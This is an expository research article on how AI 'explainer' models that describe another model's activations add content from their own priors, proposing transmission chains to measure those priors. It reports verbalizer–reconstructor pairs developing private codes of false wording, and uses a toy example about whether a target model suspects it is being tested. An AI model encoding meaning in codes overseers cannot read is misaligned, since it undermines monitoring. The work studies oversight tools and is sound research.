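# Using transmission chains to measure the priors of language models that explain other models

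## Language models that explain other language models

A large language model computes with long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. To study one such model, called the target model, researchers can have a second language model, called the explainer, write an English description of those numbers or of the behaviour they produce. The explainer has its own expectations, which come from the text it learned from and the choices of the people who set it up. These expectations can end up in the explanation, where they look just like findings about the target. Psychologists have long used transmission chains to study what people expect, and these chains also offer a way to measure an explainer's expectations.

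An explainer can invent details about the text a model was reading. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports an example. The researchers gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", followed by a line break. They recorded the model's activation at the line break. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model holds at one layer and one token position (a token is a word or a piece of one). From this activation, the explainer wrote five short paragraphs, which described the text as playful verse about an animal and predicted that it would probably end on "rabbit". The paragraphs also contained a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a line that began "Wearing my white jacket", neither of which was in the prompt. Anthropic's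 announcement of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), uses the jacket line as its example of a hallucination.

At least some of those five paragraphs came from the activation. The researchers rewrote the explanation so that the rabbit became a mouse, converted the old and new versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the target model's activation at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the results were odd. So the rabbit has some effect on what the model does next. Nobody has shown this for the white jacket, and the explainer most likely added it.

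Much of the explanation is neither as well supported as the rabbit nor as clearly wrong as the jacket. "Informal, playful poetry" accurately describes the couplet, but an explainer that had picked up only a hint of verse from the vector could have filled in the rest from its general knowledge of such poems. Readers can catch the jacket error by checking the prompt, but they can't check claims about what the model plans or believes in the same way.

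### Priors, biases and chains

Suppose a stranger mentions that he is forty, and you have to guess how old he will be when he dies. You would probably guess about eighty. You can rule out every lifespan shorter than forty, but you learn little from his age about the longer ones. The rest of your guess comes from what you already knew about how long people live. That knowledge, expressed as a probability for each possible lifespan before you hear his age, is a prior. More generally, a prior is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees the data.

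Inductive bias, a broader term than prior, is whatever makes a learner favour some conclusions over others that fit the data equally well. A prior is one way to write that bias down. Nobody has written one down for a language model, whose biases are encoded in its billions of weights, so people have to infer them from what the model does.

An explainer needs a prior, because without any expectations it could not write a sentence. Eighty is a good guess because the knowledge behind it is good, but it becomes a problem when someone treats it as a measurement of the stranger.

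A transmission chain is a sequence of learners in which each sees only what the previous one produced, as in the children's game of telephone. The original message gradually fades, and each learner's expectations shape what it passes on. Under conditions described in a later section, the output of a long chain comes to match what the learners expected before they saw any message.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

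The explainer in the couplet case was the verbalizer in a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. A verbalizer takes an activation as input and describes it in words. The other half of an NLA, the reconstructor, is a model that turns the description back into an activation. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can mark a description right or wrong, but people can measure whether the description is enough to rebuild the activation.

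The target model's weights stay fixed. Researchers run text through the model, record the activation $h$ at a chosen layer $l$, and scale each activation to length one. In the three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for most of their evaluations, $l$ is about two-thirds of the way up.

The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target. Its input is a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector in four or five snippets of text, and a special token marks where the vector goes. A language model ordinarily begins by converting each token into a vector, called the token's embedding. Here the software replaces the special token's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes as any language model does, drawing one token at a time from its probabilities, so two runs on the same activation can give different descriptions.

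The reconstructor is a copy of the target that stops at layer $l$. It processes the description $z$ inside another fixed prompt. A learned affine map (multiply by a matrix, add a vector) then converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of $h$. The source text never reaches it. Training aims to make the squared distance between estimate and original small, on average over activations and over the descriptions that the verbalizer samples:

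$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

$AV$ is the verbalizer and $AR$ the reconstructor. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error of a system that always answers with the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

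If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.50 and the NLA brought it down to 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The Claude NLAs ended up between 0.6 and 0.8.

That number is computed by comparing vectors, without checking the description's claims. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence may contain enough to pick out an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede the premise that nothing in the loss requires a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to $h$. Something else has to keep the descriptions in sensible English, and another model's guesses are used for this.

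### The warm start and the penalty

A fresh copy of the target writes nonsense about a layer-$l$ activation inserted in place of a word, because it was never trained on such inputs. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers truncated text snippets at random points, recorded the target's activation at the last remaining token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write about the truncated text without access to the activation. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's text from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from Claude's text.

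The researchers asked Claude to imagine a language model predicting the next words, to name the four or five features most important for the prediction, and to concentrate on what that model must be "thinking about". They did not ask for a plain summary. One snippet, on Korean history, breaks off at "Annals of the Jos". Claude wrote that the dynasty's name had to be completed and that the text was keeping to a formal chronicle style. These are sensible guesses from the text, but the target's activation may not have held any of this information.

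Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and "inevitably introduces unknown biases into the bottleneck". They used mostly ordinary text instead of chat transcripts because they thought the biases might do less harm where there was no assistant character for Claude to second-guess, though they say they did not study this carefully. One visible trace is the format of Claude's summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, which persisted through all the later training.

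The warm start typically brings the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it further. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, the reconstructor's error on each one sets its reward, and training makes the higher-reward descriptions more probable. The reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step on the same batch. Training also applies a penalty to the verbalizer. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), who retrained NLAs on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, describe it as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty toward the warm-started model. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's probabilities move further from those it had at the end of the warm start. This is a precaution, because in early experiments without a warm start, some runs drifted into garbled text even as the FVE went up.

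The warm start is thus an anchor as well as a starting point, and a little algebra shows how it pulls. Let $\pi_0(z \mid h)$ be the probability that the warm-started verbalizer gives to description $z$, let $r(h,z)$ be the reward, and let $\beta$ be the weight on the penalty. Hold the reconstructor still. The verbalizer $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\left[r(h,z)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

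is then

$$\pi^*(z \mid h) = \frac{\pi_0(z \mid h)\; e^{\,r(h,z)/\beta}}{Z(h)}$$

where $Z(h)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. (The objective can be rewritten as $\beta \log Z(h) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.) This has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard recipe for updating a prior on evidence: what the learner favoured beforehand, multiplied by how well each candidate fits. Now take two descriptions from which the reconstructor does equally well. Their exponential terms cancel, and the trained verbalizer prefers one to the other in exactly the ratio that the warm-started model did.

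Real training only approximates this, because the reconstructor keeps changing and runs stop before they reach the optimum. $\pi_0$ is also an unusual prior, since it already depends on the activation. Still, when several descriptions allow equally good reconstruction, the formula favors the ones that are more likely under $\pi_0$, a model that learned its descriptions from Claude's guesses.

### Other kinds of explainer

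An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions about an activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. These were questions about an assistant's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words before or after the activation. No reconstructor scores the answers. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong and that, because they were not trained to express uncertainty, they frequently answer even when confidence is low.

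A model can also explain activations without being trained to do so. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) take an activation from one run of a model and patch it into another run, at the position of the X in a prompt such as "Tell me facts about X". The model then continues the text. They warn that the computation after the patch can add information, so a fact in the output may not have been in the activation.

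Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, met the same problem with a similar method. If the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", did the activation hold the whole statement, or just the mountain? Their answer was to score each word by how much more probable it becomes with the activation in place than without it, given the prompt and the words already written:

$$\text{score}_i = P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_{<i})$$

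A word scores near zero if the model would have written it anyway after "Mount Everest". This separates the activation's contribution from the model's own expectations, but information that the activation does encode also scores near zero if the model would have expected it regardless.

The remaining explainers read examples of the target's behaviour instead of taking an activation as input. The examples are passages of text, with numbers showing how strongly some part of the target responded to each word. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 in this way to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. Most later methods also select the passages with the strongest responses, according to *Circuit Insights* (2025). *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that these passages are often so alike that they bias the explainer toward their literal surface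 pattern. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the random draw of examples for one small model and found that the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in one standard score, while the design of the tool under evaluation accounted for less than 7%.

### Where a prior can enter

A verbalizer's weights carry knowledge from pretraining. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions a person called Alice and a question about which country she comes from. The verbalizer may read the country from the target's activation, or it may recover only the name and answer from its own knowledge of Alice. If the verbalizer began as a copy of the target, as in an NLA, it will tend to name the same country either way, so a correct answer does not show which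 source it used.

The warm start also shapes the explainer's prior, as does any other supervised training on activations. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some activation oracles first to reproduce the text that preceded an activation, and then to answer questions. In one evaluation, the oracles trained on two or three million sequences in the first stage ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text.

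The prompt matters too, since simple rewordings of a question changed the scores of the same team's oracles by as much as ten percent in either direction. One pair of wordings was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", the second of which contains a ready-made answer. An NLA's prompt is the same for every activation, so it gives no such hint. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post for the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, count this as an advantage because explainers that work from examples have many settings that people choose by feel, whereas verbalizers "simply read the activations and output text". That seems too generous, since somebody also chose the warm-start prompt by feel, and a user who wants to change it has to retrain the NLA.

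The length limit is the least obvious way for priors to enter a description. An NLA's description must be under 500 tokens, and the training activations came from contexts longer than that, so the verbalizer cannot copy out the whole text and has to select. Reconstruction error guides the selection, but so do habits learned in the warm start, in which Claude had at most 200 words to describe four or five features. The format also sets a minimum, because an activation that encodes one clear thing still gets four or five snippets, and the verbalizer has to find something to put in each. The explainer in *SAE Interprets MoE* could answer "Uninterpretable" when its evidence showed no consistent pattern, but the fixed prompt of an NLA doesn't offer that option.

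## Evidence that explainers add content of their own

A verbalizer could have strong priors without them affecting its descriptions. Testing whether they do requires cases where the priors and the activation would lead to different words. Li and colleagues showed, by removing the activation, that the benchmarks from early work on verbalizers did not provide such cases.

### Right answers without the activation

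The main benchmark Li and colleagues examined tests simple facts, such as the currency of the United States. The target model processes a text that mentions the subject, and the verbalizer gets the activation together with a question. Its answer counts as correct if the right word appears in the first twenty tokens. Li and colleagues ran two verbalizers, both built from copies of the target. Patchscopes receives the activation at a single token. The test patches this activation into each layer in turn and accepts a correct answer from any of them. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) is trained to answer questions about activations and receives them at every token. For comparison, an ordinary copy of the same model received the text and the question, with no activation.

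On Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six kinds of fact, LIT and the model that had only the text each got 64% of the questions right, and Patchscopes got 38%. On Ministral-8B, the text-only model got 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. LIT did better than the text-only model on some questions, such as which sport an athlete plays (84% against 76% on Llama), but on most of the benchmark the activations added nothing that the model couldn't get from the text.

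As in the example of Alice's country, LIT could have recovered only the text and answered from its own memory, though equal scores don't prove that it ignored what the target had computed. To test whether this is possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the activations, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama. With activations from every token, this two-step method matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of fact and fell short on the two about athletes. So when LIT answers "dollar", the benchmark can't show whether the target's activations held "dollar" or only "United States".

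### When the two models know different facts

To separate the two routes, Li and colleagues gave the models different knowledge. They invented people, assigned each one a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and fine-tuned the target, but not the verbalizer, on biographies and interviews containing these facts. If the verbalizer could name a person's favourite food when given the target's activations, the answer must have come from the target.

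The data came in three versions. In the first, the facts about each person fit the stereotypes associated with their name. In the second, the facts were shuffled among the people, so names gave no hint. In the third, both the people and the facts were made up. LIT named the right country 72% of the time in the stereotyped version and 3% of the time in the shuffled one. In the made-up version, both LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes, although the target model had learned the facts.

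The shuffled version also shows where the wrong answers came from. Li and colleagues found that the verbalizer's answers scored higher against the original, unshuffled facts than against the facts the target had learned. Suppose the target has learned that a woman with an Italian name comes from Japan. The verbalizer detects the name and answers "Italy". That answer comes from the verbalizer's own association of such names with Italy, but someone who didn't know about the shuffling would take it as a report on the target.

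Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement, so that the verbalizer had learned the made-up facts and the target had not. A verbalizer that reported only what the target had learned would score zero. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Some of this could be luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but only the verbalizer had learned what those values were. LIT averaged 27% over the six attributes in this setup and 24% in a companion run where the target had also learned the facts, so the target's training on the facts made no visible difference.

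*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes these results to mean that explanations draw on the verbalizer's own processing instead of the target's. That seems right for the verbalizers in the experiment, but both were answering questions. As *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) points out, a verbalizer that answers a question mixes reading the activation with working out an answer, and its prior knowledge enters when it works out the answer. Li and colleagues didn't test an NLA, which receives no question, and their models had only eight billion parameters.

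There is also good evidence that NLAs get some content from the target. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on copies of a model, each fine-tuned to conceal a different secret word. The verbalizer had trained only on the original model. At the start of a conversation, where the text was identical for all copies, it produced the secret word of the copy being tested at 12% to 25% of positions. Since the text and the verbalizer were the same each time, the word can only have come from the activations.

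Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found something similar for facts that a model picks up from a text but fails to report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of someone writing in English. They gave Qwen either the text or an NLA's descriptions of four to eight of Qwen's activations from processing it. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried. The verbalizer may have made some of the inferences, but it was not given the text, so at least the clues had to come through the activations.

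### Changing the warm start

An NLA has no question to bias it, but Claude's guesses in the warm start might bias it. Researchers have tested this by spoiling the guesses. They used Anthropic's released code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 documents instead of the usual 100,000, and changed only the text Claude supplied. With normal guesses, the NLA reached an FVE of 0.70.

In the simplest test, they added one sentence to the end of every guess: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer ended every description with this sentence. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in under 100 iterations, about an eighth of the run. Next, they had Claude work a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, so that a remark about an unfinished list became a remark about Carthage's merchant networks. This took a little longer to remove, with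 9% of descriptions still mentioning Carthage after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 200. At the end, two descriptions in a thousand mentioned Carthage, neither of them affectionately, and one of the two was about Carthage College.

In the third test, the researchers told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century and that the organisers had listed exactly four compulsory materials. However, it usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. At the end of the warm start, the reconstructor was much worse at rebuilding activations from these statements than from normal guesses, with an FVE of 0.33 against 0.61. Reinforcement learning then closed nearly the whole gap, and the NLA that had started from false statements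 finished at 0.68.

Training made the NLA with the false warm start only slightly more truthful. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the descriptions of 1,000 new texts claim by claim, with instructions to give partial credit generously. The score for plausible claims rose from 0.08% to 0.7% for the NLA with the false warm start and fell from 21% to 7.6% for the normal NLA. Two explainers can therefore score almost the same on the measure that training improves, even when the share of plausible content in their descriptions differs tenfold.

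### Why the Carthage sentence went and the falsehoods stayed

Hold the verbalizer fixed for a moment, and ignore the scaling of vectors to length one. The best a reconstructor can do with a description $z$ is to answer with the average of all the activations that lead to $z$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\min} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \mathbb{E}[h \mid z]\rVert^2\right]$$

In this formula, the description is only a label for a group of activations. If the verbalizer wrote "bread" for every text about dogs and "dogs" for every text about bread, a reconstructor trained on those descriptions would learn the swap and the loss would be the same. A sentence that the verbalizer writes for every activation is useless as a label because it doesn't divide the activations into groups. It also takes up part of the 150 tokens each description was allowed.

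The penalty that holds the verbalizer near its warm start pulls the other way. Take a description $z$ that ends with the Carthage sentence and a description $z'$ that uses those tokens for something else. By the formula for the trained verbalizer in the previous section, $z'$ becomes the more probable of the two when

$$\frac{r(h,z') - r(h,z)}{\beta} > \ln\frac{\pi_0(z \mid h)}{\pi_0(z' \mid h)}$$

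The right-hand side is large for the Carthage sentence because the warm-started verbalizer almost always wrote it, but the improvement in reconstruction was evidently larger. Now let $z$ contain "Portuguese fishing villages" and let $z'$ contain "Latin America" instead. If the verbalizer has been writing "Portuguese fishing villages" for just those activations, the two descriptions are equally good labels. The left-hand side is then about zero, and the verbalizer keeps writing the false description because the warm start made it more likely.

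This explanation assumes that the false statements carry information, but some of them may not. Much of the information could have come from Claude's correct quotations of the last word. In earlier tests on such NLAs, removing the final paragraph, which describes the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs had little effect. The researchers also trained an NLA on only the final paragraphs of Claude's normal guesses, and it reached 0.67. In a later quick experiment, the warm start was a quotation of the last 64 tokens of the text. That NLA also reached 0.67, and it invented passages with roughly the right subject or tone and usually the right last word.

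By contrast, the forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that the wrong details do affect the reconstructor's output. A judge model found that the source text didn't support about 90% of the specific names, numbers and quotations in descriptions from an NLA trained on Qwen 3.6-27B. Swapping these specifics for others of the same kind, such as Austin for Redmond, lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and styles but keeping the specifics lowered it by only 0.072. The first drop overstates how much information the original specifics carried, because each swap also adds a misleading one. But there would have been no drop if the specifics had no effect on the reconstructor's output.

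The explanations probably contain a few accurate words about the end of the text and more wrong words that vary with the subject. The experiments are small, and results from a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 may not hold for larger models. A much larger share of the claims from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 are plausible, though its FVE is lower, at 0.61.

### How often released explainers go wrong

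Lek and colleagues measured unsupported content in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split each explanation into claims and compared them with the text up to the point of the activation. To call a claim supported or contradicted, the judge had to quote the relevant passage. A claim counted as unsupported if the text had no bearing on it. Unsupported or contradicted claims made up 76% of all claims for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, 83% for Gemma-3-12B and 93% for Qwen2.5-7B. They took up more than half the tokens in the explanations from each NLA.

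This rate could include some true claims, since a claim about what the model will write next could be correct even if nothing in the text supports it. But many of the claims are clearly wrong. For example, one text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the Qwen explanation gave it as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" in one sentence.

The same explanations contain a good deal of usable information. Another judge, which saw only the explanation, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Readers who see an explainer do this well on such a test may then trust the names it gives.

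Lek and colleagues also followed three NLAs through training. They combined the share of unsupported claims with a count of writing defects into one index, and its correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, a Swiss open model. High correlations are easy to get when two quantities both drift upward over a training run, and the measures of unsupported content rose by 11 percentage points at most. Meanwhile the explanations got better at distinguishing similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". So they became more informative and less reliable together. (A variant called Flow-NLA, whose reconstructor models the whole range of activations that fit a description, kept most of the gain with a much smaller rise in unsupported claims.)

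Other teams saw different trends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat through training, and in the Carthage experiments the normal NLA got clearly worse. The teams used different models and judges, which may explain the disagreement. None of the three teams found that normally trained NLAs became more truthful as reconstruction improved. One possible reason, suggested by Bazzani and Mossing, is that content more useful for rebuilding the vector displaces content that is less useful. In their twelve training runs, every test score rose steeply over the first 100 iterations, but the scores for a book's period and for the method behind a maths answer then fell while reconstruction kept improving.

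### Themes, details and repetition

The Opus 4.6 NLA was right more often about the theme of a text than about its specifics. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran it on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the NLA's claims that could be checked against the text and sort them by specificity. "The content concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty" is a claim about a theme, a claim that the text mentions a man named Jungjong is about an entity, and an alleged quotation is a detail. About 64% of the claims about themes were right, compared with 28% for entities and 24% for details.

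Most of the false claims were near misses. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA wrote that the text cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the official annals of the Joseon dynasty. The text did not cite them by that name, but someone who knew only that it was about Korean records might well guess them. *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, a post about an independently invented version of the NLA, has a simpler example. For a text about Alice and some apples, the verbalizer wrote "Sarah" for "Alice" and "he" for "she", and gave the number of apples as five, six or ten.

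Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token had appeared in the earlier descriptions. Recurring claims were more likely to be true, and in practice the team gives them more weight. Checking for recurrence helps discard random errors, but it is much less effective against errors that come from the verbalizer's prior. Neighbouring activations often lack the same information, and the verbalizer tends to fill the gap in the same way each time. For example, if it has a prior that Korean records are the *Sillok*, it can name the *Sillok* at ten tokens in a row.

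As a further check, they deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. They found these differences only on average and judged the reconstructor a weak verifier of individual claims.

### Three causes of a false claim

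A false claim in a description can have at least three causes, only one of which is a prior in the relevant sense.

**A prior fills a gap.** When the verbalizer lacks information about some point, it writes what it finds most likely. The activation may not contain the information, or the verbalizer may be unable to extract it. The country guessed from a person's name is an example, and the *Sillok* probably is too.

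**A convention has replaced the ordinary meaning.** The wording is false as English, but it varies regularly with the activation and the reconstructor can decode it. The false warm start can leave such conventions behind, and joint training can create new ones. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports this in small models trained on template stories, where the true value of every blank was known. In all five runs of the standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed "private codes", false words on which the reconstruction depended. One code filled a blank whose value appeared only later in the text, so the activation could not have contained that value.

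**Noise.** Because the verbalizer samples its words, an unlikely one sometimes comes up. Misspellings and unfinished phrases are the clearest cases.

Dingeto tests for a code by changing one claim to a false alternative and checking whether the reconstruction gets worse, first with the verbalizer's own partner and then with a reconstructor that has never seen the pair's output. For the coded words, the share of claims whose alteration hurt the reconstruction fell from 53–89% with the partner to 8–23% with the independent reconstructor. For true claims, the effect remained with both reconstructors. If the independent reconstructor were simply worse, the effect would have been lost for true claims too.

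The same kind of editing gave a different result on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto altered 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and only about 2% of the alterations clearly affected the reconstruction. The test misses a lot. In a control where the activation was known to hold a topic, the test detected that topic only 28% of the time. But a weak test can't easily account for a figure as low as 2%. The 2% figure also fits with the larger drop in the forum post, where the author swapped all the specifics in a description at once.

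Dingeto then used probes, which are linear classifiers trained to read a fact from the activation. They recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general subject. Dingeto concludes that most of the missing details were never in the activation, which would make gap-filling the main cause of the false details. That conclusion may be a little strong, because the target's own output layer did pick up some of these specifics when predicting the next word. In the template stories, the verbalizer also missed details that were in the activation. Probes could read some blanks 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

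The table lists the results each cause should produce under the tests in this section. These are predictions, and no single explainer in these studies went through all of the tests.

| Test | Prior filling a gap | Convention | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach the explainer new facts | False claims shift towards the new facts | Little change | Little change |
| Retrain from a different warm start | Some change, if the new guesses alter what the explainer expects | Wording changes a lot, FVE hardly at all | Little change |
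| Alter a claim, then change the reconstructor | Little effect with either reconstructor | Strong effect with the partner, weak with the outsider | Little effect with either reconstructor |
| Draw many descriptions of one activation | Wrong values follow the explainer's expectations | The same wrong wording returns | Wrong values scatter |

The text-only baseline isn't in the table because it produces no false claims to sort. The baseline shows that you can't tell from a benchmark where a right answer came from. Counts of unsupported claims, like those of Lek and colleagues, don't separate the causes of false claims either, since a guess, a code and a slip each count as one error.

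Repeated draws come closest to measuring the prior itself, but one or two are not enough. Counts of five, six and ten apples could be noise, or they could equally be three draws from a stable prior over how many apples people have in stories. Only a large number of draws would show the difference. Even then, each draw depends on what the activation contains. If it encodes a girl and some fruit, the draws reflect the explainer's prior given a girl and some fruit, and the results would differ for another activation.

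Measuring what the explainer expects before it receives any activation requires gradually removing the activation's contribution while keeping the explainer's. A transmission chain can do this under the right conditions, but it would not separate a prior from a convention, because the explainer brings both to every step. Researchers would still need an outside reconstructor to tell whether "Portuguese fishing villages" is an expectation or a code.

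## Why a chain of learners returns their prior

*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) describes a transmission chain in which GPT-4 was told a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If GPT-4 answered 80, a computer picked a new age at random between 1 and 80, and GPT-4 received that age in a prompt with no record of the earlier round. If the method works, the first age stops affecting the answers after enough rounds, and the answers reflect GPT-4's prior for men's lifespans.

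The proof behind this method comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Griffiths and Kalish published a short version in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning* (2005) and a full analysis in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007).

### The proof

Each learner sees some data $d$ and draws a hypothesis $h$ about what produced them. (In the formulas below, $h$ is a hypothesis, not an activation.) The probability of drawing $h$ follows Bayes' rule:

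$$p(h \mid d) = \frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{p(d)}, \qquad p(d) = \sum_{h} p(d \mid h)\,p(h)$$

Here $p(h)$ is the prior, the likelihood $p(d \mid h)$ is the probability of the data if $h$ is true, and the posterior $p(h \mid d)$ is the probability of $h$ once the learner has seen the data. After drawing a hypothesis, the learner produces new data from $p(d \mid h)$ and passes them on.

Suppose that the hypothesis at some link already follows the prior, so that each $h$ turns up with probability $p(h)$. The data produced at that link then follow $p(d)$, and the next learner draws a hypothesis $h'$ with probability

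$$\sum_{d} p(h' \mid d)\,p(d) = \sum_{d} p(d \mid h')\,p(h') = p(h')\sum_{d} p(d \mid h') = p(h')$$

The first equality is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by $p(d)$. The last holds because the probabilities of all possible data under $h'$ add up to one. So if the hypotheses follow the prior at one link, they also follow it at the next, which makes the prior a stationary distribution of the chain.

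This only shows that a chain already at the prior stays there. To show that it gets there from elsewhere, Griffiths and Kalish treat the sequence of hypotheses as a Markov chain, meaning that each hypothesis depends on the past only through the one before it. If a Markov chain has finitely many states, can get from any of them to any other, and doesn't cycle through them with a fixed period, it approaches a single stationary distribution, which here is the prior, from every starting point. They also explain informally that the first data are one piece of information, while the prior has an effect at every link.

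In a long chain, the messages also converge to a distribution, $p(d)$, which describes the data a learner would expect before seeing any. This matters for explainers because researchers can read the text an explainer writes but not the hypothesis behind it.

### Two hypotheses and one cue

Suppose copies of an explainer have to judge whether a target model suspects that it is being tested. Each copy reads a short description, which may contain a cue, a remark that the scenario looks artificial. The copy decides on either "suspects" or "does not suspect", then writes a new description for the next copy. Each copy's prior for "suspects" is 0.3. The new description contains the cue with probability 0.9 if the copy decided on "suspects" and 0.2 if it decided on "does not suspect". These numbers are made up for illustration.

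A copy that reads the cue gives "suspects" a probability of

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.41} \approx 0.659$$

Without the cue, the probability is $0.03/0.59$, or about 0.051. If one copy decides on "suspects", the next can reach the same verdict with or without the cue, and the total probability is

$$0.9 \times 0.659 + 0.1 \times 0.051 \approx 0.598$$

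If the copy decides on "does not", the chance of "suspects" at the next link is

$$0.2 \times 0.659 + 0.8 \times 0.051 \approx 0.172$$

Repeating the calculation gives the chance of "suspects" further down the chain.

| Links after the start | Starting from "suspects" | Starting from "does not" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 0.427 | 0.246 |
| 3 | 0.354 | 0.277 |
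| 4 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| 5 | 0.310 | 0.296 |

Both columns approach 0.3, the prior. The difference between them shrinks at each link by a factor of $0.598 - 0.172$, or 0.425 before rounding, so that after five links the start makes a difference of only about 1.4 percentage points. If $x_0$ is the chance of "suspects" at the start, the chance after $n$ links is

$$x_n = 0.3 + (x_0 - 0.3) \times 0.425^{\,n}$$

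Each copy selects one hypothesis or the other, so a single chain keeps switching between them and never settles at 0.3. It stays on "suspects" for about 2.5 links at a time and on "does not" for about 5.8. Over a long run, 30% of its links are on "suspects" and 41% of its messages contain the cue.

### The link to Gibbs sampling

Statisticians often need random draws from a distribution over several unknowns. Drawing all the unknowns together may be too hard, even when it is easy to draw any one of them given the rest. Gibbs sampling instead starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly redraws each unknown in turn while holding the others fixed. After enough rounds, the values behave like draws from the full distribution.

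The two unknowns in the example are the hypothesis and the cue, and their joint probabilities fit in a small table.

| | Cue | No cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Does not | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

A Gibbs sampler for this table uses only the proportions within each row and each column. Given the cue, it picks "suspects" or the other hypothesis in the ratio 27 to 14. Given "suspects", it picks cue or no cue in the ratio 27 to 3. A learner in the chain makes the same two draws, the first when it interprets a message and the second when it writes one. In the long run, the sampler visits each row in proportion to its total, and the row totals are the prior. Casella and George (1992), in *Explaining the Gibbs Sampler*, prove this long-run result for two yes-or-no unknowns, assuming that each value can follow any other.

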